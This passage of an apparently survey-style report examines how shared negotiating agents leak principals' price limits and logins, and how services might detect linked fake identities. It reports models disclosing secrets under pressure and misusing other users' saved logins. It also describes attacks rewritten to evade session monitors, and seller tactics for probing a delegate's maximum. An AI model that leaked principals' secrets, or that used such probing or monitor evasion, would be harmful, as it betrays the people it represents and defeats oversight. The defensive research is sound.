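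| As a note from an earlier session, no owner named | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| As a note from an earlier session "for" a named person | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The notes in the last two rows are identical apart from the names. Across all such comparisons, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one. A name added at the end was much less reliable. In one run, DeepSeek bought earbuds with the other person's saved card despite the name.

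Notes that named the wrong owner protected a login little better than notes that named no owner. When the notes named the current user as the owner of another person's login, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 used that login in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the model and wording. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from the authenticated session and keeping a separate store for each user. Separate stores were the only arrangement that stopped other people's logins from being retrieved at all.

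The same mistake could happen with a price limit, though the experiment didn't test this. Suppose the bakery's owner forgets to give a maximum, and the service finds an unlabelled note from the café saying "maximum for espresso machine: $6,000". The bakery's delegate might adopt that limit and bargain up to it. The bakery could then overpay, and the seller could learn the café's maximum from the bakery's offers.

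A shared note can also do harm without revealing a secret. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at agents that serve a whole team from shared knowledge, where information that is correct for one user can quietly spoil the result for another, even though nobody is trying to extract anything. For example, if the café insists on free delivery and the service saves that as a general rule, the bakery's delegate may turn down a good machine over a $50 delivery charge.

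### One agent holding everyone's secrets

A service might also give the same agent several principals' information at once. The agent then has to decide, message by message, who may know what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train models mostly on conversations with a single user. The interfaces the researchers tested have only one slot for a user's messages, so they had to put everyone's messages there and write each speaker's name in the text.

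The benchmark Muses-Bench tested 26 models. In its privacy test, an agent guarded protected information, such as a salary database, while simulated colleagues, some with permission to access it and some without, asked about it for up to ten turns. In some versions, those without permission falsely claimed to have it, applied pressure or played a role. The privacy score measures how well the agent kept the information from people without permission, and the utility score measures how well it served people with permission.

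| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Privacy scores generally fell as conversations went on, mostly in the first six turns. Claude Sonnet 5's score dropped from 99.7 in the first turn to 91.1 in the tenth. In a closer comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and the model disclosed something to an unauthorised person in 36% of conversations. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100 throughout, but its utility score was only about 61.

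To see whether the other users made a difference, the researchers reran the conversations for four models with only one person talking to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected secrets better when it was alone with the attacker, scoring 89.6 instead of 78.3. The other three models did worse, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 100 to 68.1. The researchers suggest that the presence of legitimate users helps those three models follow the policy. All four models served authorised users better one at a time.

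A service therefore can't assume that a model that keeps secrets when serving one customer will also keep them when serving several, or the reverse. The test involved colleagues in one organisation and counted disclosures of specific protected information. A rival buyer would have more to gain from asking than a colleague would, and could also use hints.

### Learning how the service bargains

The behavioural channel doesn't require such a mistake. Earlier examples assumed that the seller had worked out how the café's delegate makes offers, and a shared service makes this easy. The seller signs up as a buyer, gives its new delegate a maximum of $5,000, negotiates against it, and writes down its offers. The seller then repeats this with other maximums.

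Suppose the service uses the three-round rule from earlier, whose first offer is a third of the way from $4,000 to the principal's maximum. The seller can learn this rule from a few practice runs. When the café's delegate opens with $4,667, the seller multiplies the extra $667 by three, adds it to $4,000 and gets the café's limit, about $6,000.

A language model's offers are less regular, but practice still helps the seller. For the delegate whose opening offers average $1,000 below its maximum, with a standard deviation of $300, 36 practice negotiations will give the seller the average gap to within about $50. The café's first offer will then reveal its maximum to within about $300. Practice also corrects a mistaken belief about the gap, which repeat visits to the café couldn't do.

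Two experiments support parts of this argument. Rani's attackers learned to guess limits by training on simulated negotiations where they knew the answers, and Fairoze and colleagues' model learned to detect memories by training on Claude's replies. But nobody seems to have published a test in which an attacker practises on a real negotiating service and then negotiates with a stranger's delegate, so the size of this leak is unknown.

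#### Why separate storage doesn't help

If the service keeps the café's and bakery's records completely apart, the bakery's delegate will behave in the same way whether the café's maximum is $4,500 or $6,000. The bakery's conversations then have a privacy loss of zero for the café's maximum, which closes the data channel. (This assumes the service doesn't also train its model on the café's negotiations.)

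In the café's own conversations, though, the delegate has to use the café's maximum, and its replies depend on that number as much as before. The seller can interpret those replies without anyone else's records, because it chose the limits in its practice runs.

Practice can't increase the leak beyond the bound ε, which holds even against someone who knows the exact probability of each of the delegate's replies. Practice only removes the extra protection the café had against a seller who was new to the service.

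The service can weaken the behavioural channel by making offers depend less on the limit. If the delegate bases its opening offer on the market price, that offer reveals nothing about the café's maximum, although a later refusal still might. The service could also give each principal its own secret gap, drawn once from a range such as $500 to $1,500. Practice runs would reveal the range but not the café's gap, so the seller's estimate of the maximum would typically be off by about $290, however many times it returned. But the café would lose some deals if its gap were wide.

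A ceiling below the café's real maximum helps here too, because the seller's calculation will lead only to the ceiling.

### Two buyers and one seller

Now suppose the service represents both the café, which would pay up to $6,000, and the bakery, which would pay up to $5,500. The seller has one machine and would accept $4,000 for it. No published experiment seems to have tested this situation, so what follows is inference.

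If one agent holds both buyers' limits, the seller can ask it about either buyer, and each buyer can ask about the other. Muses-Bench suggests that some models would eventually answer. Separate agents that share a memory store have the weaknesses that Mudgal and colleagues found. If the stores are also separate, secrets can leak only through the agents' behaviour, but one round of practice still lets the seller infer both buyers' limits.

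The service also has to decide whose interests to serve. Yang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent with several principals as trying to maximise a weighted sum of their gains, within rules about whose requests come first and who may see what:

w₁ × (gain to principal 1) + w₂ × (gain to principal 2) + …

If the two buyers compete, the price should rise until the bakery drops out at $5,500, so the café would gain about $500 and the bakery nothing. A service that gives both buyers equal weight could increase their combined gain by withdrawing the bakery at once. The café might then pay only $4,000 and gain $2,000, while the bakery would still get nothing. But the bakery would be paying for a delegate that never tries to win, and rival buyers who arrange this are usually breaking the law.

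The service could instead let both delegates compete and let each see the other's limit. The café's delegate might then offer $5,510 immediately because the bakery can't match it. A seller who knows that one service represents both buyers could infer the bakery's maximum from that offer, and so could the café's owner. To compete fairly, each delegate would have to bargain as though it had never seen the other's file, which is much easier to ensure if the service doesn't give it access to that file.

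### The same service on both sides

The conflict is sharper when the service represents both the café and the seller, though this is also an inference. At any price *p* from $4,000 to $6,000, the café gains $6,000 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − $4,000. These gains always total $2,000, so an agent that weights them equally has no reason to prefer one price over another. If it gives the café's gain even 1% more weight, the best price becomes $4,000 and the seller gains nothing. A small bias towards the customer who pays higher fees could therefore give that customer the entire $2,000.

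A service could avoid this by always splitting the difference. The café and the seller would each tell it their limit, and it would set the price halfway between them, at $5,000. But this rule reveals both limits, even if the service never shows anyone a record. The seller knows its own minimum and the price, so it can work out the café's maximum:

2 × $5,000 − $4,000 = $6,000

That no longer matters for the espresso machine, which has been sold, but it matters a great deal if the seller is also the café's roaster and the two of them will agree on a new price next month.

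Splitting the difference also rewards lying. If the café claims that its maximum is $5,000, the price falls to $4,500. If the seller also claims a minimum of $5,200, there is no deal, even though both would have gained from one. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem mentioned earlier rules out fully solving this problem.

A single agent negotiating for both sides would also need to record who heard each statement. The café might tell the service privately that it can pay $6,000, then offer $5,000 in the joint negotiation. A memory store that labels records only by user would mark both figures as the café's. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) points out that such labels can't separate what a user said one-to-one from what they said in a group, and proposes labelling each record with its audience instead.

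Giving each side its own agent and its own memory store avoids most of these problems. Anthropic's employee market gave each person a separate agent, but Anthropic didn't measure whether an agent could infer the habits of a counterparty built on the same model.

The operator is in the best position to learn those habits, because it can see every customer's limits and offers. If it trains its sellers' delegates on past deals to get higher prices, they may learn to infer a buyer's limit from how the buyer's delegate bargains. The café could ask the operator not to train on its negotiations, and *Isolated but Exposed* notes that ChatGPT's business workspaces exclude conversations from training. But the sellers' delegates could still learn how the shared delegate behaves from other buyers' deals.

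## Can an agent tell that separate sessions or counterparties belong together?

A delegate must be able to link sessions before it can repeat its old offer to a returning seller or keep one running total for seven fake dealers. The seller will try to hide the link, so the delegate or the service that runs it has to look for things the identities have in common.

### What linked identities may share

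Most systems that look for fraudulent accounts use persistent identities, maps of who deals with whom, metadata, the content of messages or the timing of activity, according to *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026). In a negotiation, the main signals would be these:

| Signal | Who can see it | Why honest dealers might share it |
|---|---|---|
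| Account and payment details | A marketplace or payment company | They are branches of one firm |
| Network data, such as internet addresses | The service that carries the messages | They use the same office or AI selling service |
| Timing | Anyone who keeps a log | They answered the same advertisement |
| Wording | Anyone who keeps the messages | The same AI model wrote for them |
| Pattern of questions | Anyone who logs prices and answers | They follow the same market price |

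Shared payment details are strong evidence that two identities belong together, but the café's fake dealers never get paid. They ask their questions and disappear, so only the identity that finally sells the machine needs a bank account. A marketplace could still get this evidence by asking every dealer for a card at sign-up.

Wording can reveal who wrote a message when people write a lot about themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used language models to match accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. The method found 45.1% of the true matches, and 99% of the matches it reported were correct. On the harder task of linking the same people across film forums on Reddit, it found only 2.8% at the same precision. Short messages about an espresso machine probably reveal even less, and an AI agent can write to each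 dealer in a different style.

### Questions that divide the same range

The seller can change its names, cards and style, but it still needs answers that narrow the same price range. In the lone seller's search, starting with the third question, each price it asked about was about halfway between the highest price the delegate had called possible and the lowest it had called too high.

These questions could be ordinary haggling if they all came under one name, since a dealer who hears that $6,500 is too high will naturally lower the price. They are suspicious when they come under three names, because one dealer's question depends on an answer that only another dealer received.

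Parallel questions can show the same dependence. After the first round, seven dealers all ask about prices between $5,750 and $6,500, the range that the earlier answers left open. If honest asking prices were spread evenly from $2,000 to $8,000, the prices of seven independent dealers would all fall in that range about once in two million times. But if such machines usually sell for about $6,000, half of all honest prices might fall there, and all seven would do so about once in 128 times.

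Khilar calls this problem the benign-coordination barrier. Linked accounts stand out only if they are more distinctive as a group than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. In that study of people copying an AI model through many accounts, monitors that compared accounts detected simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of test weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. But the monitors detected shared topics rather than bad intent. Innocent groups running the same maths test triggered one monitor in 87% to 88% of weeks, about as often as real copying did.

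The linked accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in those tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that could detect them reliably without too many false alarms. Questions were more useful for finding further accounts when the defender had already linked some. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method found 96% to 100% of the campaign's full set, but it had to be given the total number.

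A defender can also create evidence by restricting a suspicious group at random times and watching whether its work moves to other accounts, as Khilar proposes. The café's delegate could toss a coin to decide whether to answer one dealer today or tomorrow. If another dealer's prices close in only on days when the first dealer got an answer, the two are probably sharing information. In simulations, Khilar's test detected every campaign that moved its work, but 82% to 98% of the time it also flagged legitimate teams that shared work. The test also took twelve weeks, while the seller may need only an afternoon.

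### Why reading the whole log isn't enough

A service could also give a language model all the conversations and ask whether they form an attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that some misuse is impossible to detect one prompt at a time. It gives the example of people who sought remote jobs under fake identities and asked an AI for help with cover letters and interview answers, where each request was harmless by itself.

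*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, a test of detecting attacks across sessions, released in April 2026. It covers 26 types of attack on AI agents, such as collecting passwords in stages or planting false memories, but no price negotiations. The data are synthetic and come in two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set has 26 attack scenarios, one per type, along with 14 scenarios of ordinary work and 14 of innocent work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. An attack scenario averages about four attack messages, scattered among some 20 to 40 sessions.

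In the first set, a judge model could spot every attack from at least one session. For the second set, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the suspicious sessions, trying up to six times to get each one past the judge. The rewrites had to keep concrete evidence such as web addresses and file names. Afterwards, the judge could not spot 12 of the 26 attacks from any single session.

Azarafrooz compared three readers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

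- The per-session judge reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if any session breaks the agent's rules.
- The full-log reader gets every incoming message, in order, in a single prompt.
- The retained-fragment reader gets at most 50 fragments. A filter keeps messages that are unusual for the agent's role and merges the most similar ones when it runs out of space.

| Reader | Attacks detected, first set | Attacks detected, rewritten set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
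|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 (100%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full log | 23 of 26 (88%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| 50 fragments | 25 of 26 (96%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The innocent scenarios were identical in both sets, so the false alarms were too.

The full-log reader had all the evidence but caught only 5 of the 12 invisible attacks. Every log fit easily in the model's context window, with the longest filling less than 15% of it. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that a few bad sessions look like noise among many authorised ones. In six rewritten attacks, the per-session judge still flagged at least one session, while the full-log reader let the whole scenario pass. The rewritten attacks also included excuses, such as an approved security exercise, which the full-log reader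 often accepted.

Keeping only 50 fragments seems to help mainly against dilution. The retained-fragment reader caught 13 of the 14 rewritten attacks that a single session could still reveal, while the full-log reader caught 8. Of the 12 invisible attacks, which no single session could reveal, the retained-fragment reader caught 6 and the full-log reader caught 5. The retained-fragment reader's better overall score is therefore weak evidence that it can connect fragments that each look innocent, which is what the café needs.

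Results were mixed for the attacks closest to the café's problem. In one, an attacker pieced together sensitive information from many harmless questions. The retained-fragment reader caught this attack in both sets, but the full-log reader missed it in both. In another, the attacker kept changing identity, and only the full-log reader caught the rewritten version. The filter had probably dropped the identity changes because they no longer looked unusual. It might drop test prices too, because it is normal for a dealer to name a price.

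These are single scenarios, and even the overall comparison is small. The two readers that looked across sessions disagreed on eight rewritten attacks, and the retained-fragment reader was right about seven. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The judge, the readers and the rewriter were all Claude models, so another company's models might behave differently. The prompts were first drafts, and the retained-fragment reader had its own prompt, which may account for some of its lead. Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, a security company.

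A larger experiment supports the general idea of looking across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) split hacking tasks among accounts and hid them in ordinary traffic. Their monitor grouped similar conversations as they arrived and asked a language model to examine a group once enough suspicion had built up. With ten innocent conversations for every malicious one, it detected 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of innocent conversations. With a hundred innocent conversations for every malicious one, it wrongly blocked 4.3% of innocent conversations when detecting 85% of attacks, compared with 9.0% for a monitor that judged each conversation separately.

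Testers could sometimes hide a connection from Brown and colleagues' monitor by renaming files or using different words for the same task. A seller testing prices has less freedom to disguise the connection, because each offer has to state a price.

### How Anthropic linked thousands of accounts

The best field evidence comes from distillation, which is training one AI model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation in February 2026.

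Anthropic says it used almost every kind of signal in the table above. It traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity helped. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Variations of one prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Moonshot used a mix of account types, which made the operation harder to recognise, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

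A later, larger case shows that a ban may achieve little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request contained the same prompt, and Khilar says Anthropic used it to link the accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

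Anthropic also says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Khilar considers such relays the hardest case because the questions come from real users and may look no different from anyone else's. The espresso seller could do something similar by asking genuine dealers what the café's delegate had told them. A detector would then correctly identify the dealers as separate businesses with separate bank accounts.

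These cases show that a large company can link accounts, but not how reliably. Anthropic doesn't report how many honest accounts it banned or estimate how many campaigns it missed. The campaigns it caught also left much more evidence than a dishonest seller would. The February campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, while the seller may need only six answers in total. The methods therefore suit a large marketplace or negotiating service better than a café that sees only an email address and a message.

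### When most of the dealers flagged are honest

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 honest counterparties and 20 Sybil identities. Its detector flags 90% of the Sybil identities and 2% of the honest counterparties:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest counterparties | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Total | 218 | 9,802 | 10,020 |

Only 18 of the 218 flags (8.3%) are correct. A detector that caught all 20 Sybil identities would raise this only to 9.1%. To make half the flags correct, the marketplace would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.18%. Axelsson likewise concludes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins.

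The example also favors the detector. The assumed rates are better than those Brown and colleagues achieved, and Sybil identities make up 0.2% of the market, far below the 2.5% at which Khilar's monitors failed.

Linking can be even harder if the detector compares identities in pairs. The 10,020 identities form about 50 million pairs, of which only 190 are pairs of Sybil identities. Even if one seller controls all 20 Sybil identities, making all 190 pairs true links, the same error rates would produce 171 correct links and about a million false ones.

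Requiring a second, independent signal would make flags much more reliable. If both tests had the rates in the example, about 16 Sybil identities and 4 honest counterparties would fail both, so 80% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the signals may not be independent. Two branches of one dealer may share an internet address, a price list and an AI selling service, and would then fail several tests together.

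The café may also have higher prior odds than the marketplace that its counterparties are linked. If seven strangers offer the same rare machine on one afternoon, the café has reason to suspect a link before it runs any detector.

#### What to do about a flag

Refusing to deal with everyone flagged would usually be a mistake. Suppose each Sybil identity would cost a buyer $1,000 by exposing that buyer's maximum. Refusing all 218 flagged identities would block 18 Sybils and save buyers $18,000, but it would also turn away 200 honest dealers. That is worthwhile only if access to an honest dealer is worth less than $90 on average. The real threshold is probably lower, since several identities may be trying to learn the same buyer's maximum.

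An honest dealer who is refused loses a sale and may never find out why. The same dealers could be refused repeatedly, because sharing an office or using a popular AI selling service will look suspicious every time.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for waiting before responding to alarms, instead of acting on every one or ignoring them all. Waiting works less well against a dealer who needs only two rounds of questions. The delegate could instead keep bargaining with the flagged dealers but treat them as one party, giving them all the same noisy offer and a shared limit on test prices. An honest dealer would get vaguer answers but could still sell the machine. The service could also ask for proof of identity, as Anthropic does with some suspicious accounts, so that it no longer has to guess whether the dealers are one party.

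### The privacy of everyone else

The marketplace has to compare the conversations of 10,000 honest counterparties to find 20 Sybil identities. Even from a log of only prices and dates, the operator would learn how low a price each dealer tends to accept.

Investigations can expose outsiders too. The conversations Anthropic traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of whom probably didn't know their messages had gone to Claude.

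The same methods can also expose people who have good reasons to use a new name. A café might use one to stop its roaster from charging more because of past purchases, but the roaster could still recognize the café by comparing wording, timing and order sizes. The techniques in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* go further and can connect a pseudonymous account to a real identity.

Linking can itself leak information. Khilar warns that a monitor that pools everyone's questions may open side channels, or indirect ways to learn about other users. Suppose the café's delegate becomes guarded about prices near $5,750 only after another dealer has asked about them. A newcomer who gets a guarded answer can infer that it has a competitor. Being equally guarded with everyone from the start would avoid this leak without linking anybody, but honest dealers would find the delegate harder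 to bargain with.

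## What do identity checks prevent?

The café could ask each of the seven dealers to prove its identity instead of looking for signs that they are really one. A reliable check would give the delegate one record per party, so a cap of two test prices would apply to the seller as a whole, however many email addresses it had. This requires someone to vouch for each dealer, or something that makes a second identity expensive.

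### Why a name proves so little

The basic result comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which considers a computer that knows other parties only through their messages. Such a computer can tell whether two names belong to different parties in three ways: from an authority it trusts, from its own tests, or from parties it has already accepted.

The only useful test is a task that one party can't do under two names at once. Suppose the delegate gives every dealer one minute to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop the full minute. A seller with the computing power of 50 laptops can then pass as 50 dealers. The delegate must also test all the dealers at the same time. If it tests one on Monday and another on Tuesday, a seller with a single laptop can pass both tests and add names without limit.

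Requiring recommendations doesn't stop one seller from posing as many dealers. If the delegate accepts any dealer that five accepted dealers vouch for, a seller that gets five names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Tests and recommendations are therefore safe only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone in the system tests all the names at the same time, and the number of parties required to vouch for a newcomer exceeds the number of dishonest parties. Douceur argues that no large system can meet these conditions.

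The result doesn't apply if a trusted authority certifies identities. Some systems rely on one implicitly. For example, a system that tells computers apart by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates the addresses. But the authority still has to make sure each party gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for that.

### The cost of cheap names

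*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; published 2001) models what happens when anyone can escape a bad reputation by changing names. Players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the record attached to a name, but a player can take a new name for free at any time.

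If players treated newcomers well, it would pay to cheat, change names and start again. Established players therefore have to exploit newcomers often enough to make a new name unattractive, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. They proved that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round and the same number arrives, the best average gain per round is about

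1 − α/(2 − α)

With 10% leaving each round, that is 0.95, compared with 1 if nobody could change names. The dues apply to honest newcomers too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have changed names.

The café could give every new dealer vague answers until that dealer has completed a sale. But in the model, everyone can see who cheated. If a dealer asks whether $5,000 is possible and then says the machine has just been sold, the café has nothing to report. The dealer's reputation stays clean, so it may not need a new name.

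### Credentials that name the principal

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that agents often impersonate their users, so an outside service can't tell whether it is dealing with the person or the program. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked digital records instead:

- The user's login provider signs a record of who the user is.
- A second record identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
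- The user signs a delegation that refers to both records and authorises the agent to act.

A counterparty that trusts the login provider can check all three. If three dealers' agents presented delegations from the same user, the café's delegate could treat them as one party. To avoid this, the seller would need a separate login for each fake dealer. The cost of those logins depends on the provider. If it asks only for an email address, each login costs little more than the address itself.

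Intermediaries make it harder to link an agent to the person it acts for. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authority back to the original person. A seller that works through several agencies could therefore appear to be several separate parties.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) ties each agent to a verified person and to the code it runs. An approved institution checks the user's identity. The user then proves to a blockchain program that they passed the check, without revealing their name, and the program creates a public record of all the user's agents. During a negotiation, the agent proves that its owner's face matched a stored template, that its settings match the public record, and that it ran the registered code at each step.

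The café wouldn't learn the seller's name, but it would see that seven agents had the same owner. The tests covered only computing requirements and speed. On a laptop-class chip, the agent took 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 seconds to prove its settings and about 40 seconds for each turn of the conversation, so ten turns would need over six minutes of computing. The other side could check each proof in less than a tenth of a second. The tests didn't cover whether one person could register twice, for example by passing the identity check at two institutions that don't compare their lists.

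### Proof of being one person

The café needs to know that each of the seven dealers is a separate party, but it doesn't need to know who they are. Ford and Strauss argue that the usual problems with online anonymity come from disposable identities rather than from anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each gets one online identity.

Friedman and Resnick describe how an issuer could do this without learning which identity belongs to whom. They explain it with an envelope:

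1. A dealer writes a new name on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper.
2. The dealer signs the outside with its real identity.
3. The issuer checks that it hasn't served this person before, then signs the outside too. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet.
4. The dealer opens the envelope and has a certified name that the issuer has never seen.

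A blind signature does the same job in software. The issuer could still guess the match if the new name appeared in the market a minute later, so the dealer should wait a random time before using it.

*Personhood credentials* (2024) sets out similar requirements. The issuer must give each person only one credential, store as little identifying information as it can, and make credentials expire so that a stolen or transferred one is useful only for a while. The one-credential limit applies to each issuer separately, so if the café accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might hold five.

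The café also needs the seller's name to last. A credential that produced a new, unlinkable token at every visit would show that a person was present, but that person could return as a stranger unless the tokens also capped use. Friedman and Resnick's version gives each person one lasting name per "arena", such as a marketplace or group of marketplaces. If the café buys through two marketplaces that count as separate arenas, the seller can have a name in each.

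No published test seems to have measured whether any of these credentials stops one party from questioning a negotiating agent under several names.

### What a second name should cost

A market can also charge for names. If an attack needs *m* throwaway identities at a price of *c* each, it pays only if the secret is worth more than

m × c

This table applies the test to the attacks described earlier, taking the café's maximum to be worth about $1,000 to the espresso seller:

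| Attack | Names needed | Price per name that makes it unprofitable | Total cost at $25 per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six test prices in turn, two per name | 3 | $333 | $75 |
| Seven test prices at once, in two rounds | 7 | $143 | $175 |
| Averaging 36 noisy opening offers | 36 | $28 | $900 |
| 59 test prices at once | 59 | $17 | $1,475 |

*Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents hire people, for a median of $25, to do tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks. The $25 is a rough guide to the price of borrowing someone's identity. At that price, only the crudest attack in the table loses money. The attack that needs the fewest names would cost the seller $75 and gain it about $1,000.

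The seller can also reuse its fake names. If the same three fake dealers question 20 cafés, each name must cost about $6,700 instead of $333 to make the attack unprofitable, unless each café charges its own fee.

A fee for each café would drive honest dealers away before it stopped the attack. An even split gives a dealer a profit of $1,000 on the machine. If one enquiry in ten leads to a sale, an enquiry is worth $100 on average, so honest dealers would lose money at any higher fee. The attack with three names would still be profitable at a fee of $300.

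A refundable deposit is easier on honest dealers, but someone has to decide when to keep it. If a marketplace holds a deposit from each dealer and has a 10% chance of catching a fake one, the deposit would have to be over $3,300 to make the attack with three names unprofitable. Even a 10% chance may be optimistic, because a test price looks like an ordinary offer.

Friedman and Resnick add that no single fee suits both rich and poor. A fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat may shut out honest people with little money.

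### Reputation that fake names can't inflate

Some newer systems let anyone create names but give new names almost no influence. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) treats trust as a network of links with limited capacity. Suppose the café trusts its roaster for $500, and the roaster trusts a machine dealer for $200. The café can then pay that dealer up to $200. If the dealer is dishonest and creates a thousand more names, every payment from the café to any of them still has to pass through the roaster's $200 link, so the café can lose at most $200 to all of them combined.

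A payment reserves capacity on each link it uses. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases that capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller. If the buyer complains, the capacity is permanently lost. A new provider can buy its first link from a trusted starting member for a non-refundable dollar per dollar of capacity.

In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, buyers' exposure stayed constant, whereas under two simpler reputation rules it grew in proportion to the number of identities. This limit applies only at any one moment, so total losses from repeated frauds can exceed it. The system also blocks some honest trade where participants place little trust in one another. In a network built from about six months of Ethereum payments, at most half of 100 sampled payments went through, though nearly all did in larger and denser simulated networks.

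*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) ranks unfamiliar providers for a buyer based on who else uses the providers the buyer already pays. A fraudster can invent customers, but their choices count only after they spend real money at those providers. If the fraudster controls none of those providers, its rating can't exceed what its fake customers have spent there.

The researchers simulated attacks on 813 real buyers. Getting a fraudulent provider to the top of every buyer's list cost $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers spent, compared with $358 under a common rule that counts only shared customers. Targeting just the biggest buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending.

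#### Does this protect secrets?

Both systems limit what a fraudster can gain from payments or ratings, but not what it can learn. The espresso seller asks its questions before any money changes hands. The café's delegate could refuse to talk to anyone without a good rating, which would make each fake dealer more expensive to create. But *Anduin*'s result for the biggest buyer suggests that a good rating with one particular buyer may not cost much.

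AgentValve's idea could perhaps be adapted by measuring each link's capacity in privacy loss (ε) instead of dollars. Suppose the café allowed a total ε of 0.3 for everyone who reached it through the roaster. Thirty fake dealers who came that way could then move the seller's belief from 50% to at most 57%, compared with 95% if each dealer had a separate limit of 0.1.

This would be harsher than a limit on payments, because a good deal can restore a payment limit but the café can't take back what it has disclosed. Honest dealers would also find that others had used up the allowance. No published system seems to work this way.

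### How open agent markets identify their members

AI agents had registered more than 550,000 identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate. Ramji and colleagues counted 66 million payments between March and August 2026 over x402, a system that lets software pay for web services. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 providers, and half the payments were for a cent or less.

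The number of registered identities is a poor guide to the number of separate parties. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 173,473 identities registered by May 2026 under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for identifying and rating agents on blockchains. On the three blockchains they studied, only 3%, 4% and 15% of identities had a valid description and listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 1% of owner accounts held 58.5% of the identities. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups of fake identities, and submitting a rating typically cost less than six cents.

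An ERC-8004 identity is also transferable. A seller could therefore buy an old one, with its good ratings, instead of building a reputation.

Agent commerce doesn't seem to have a settled identity standard. In early 2026, *SoK* described ERC-8004 as a draft and found no widely adopted implementation of AP2, a protocol for payments between agents. By autumn, Zhang, Luo and Kate still called ERC-8004 a proposed standard, although its contracts had been in use since January. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

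For now, the cheapest identities offer almost no protection. At the transaction fees that Zhang, Luo and Kate assume, registering an agent with AgentValve costs at most 13 cents, so 59 names would cost under $8. Registering a user and an agent with Binding Agent ID would cost at most $1.12 in fees. Any real deterrent has to come from checking the identity of the person behind the agent.

### What passes every check

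A borrowed credential can pass an identity check because both the credential and its owner are real. *Clear Human Web* notes that a credential shows that a person vouches for a program, but that the person may have handed control to someone else's agent. Short expiry dates make the seller borrow credentials more often, but this matters little if the seller needs one for only an afternoon.

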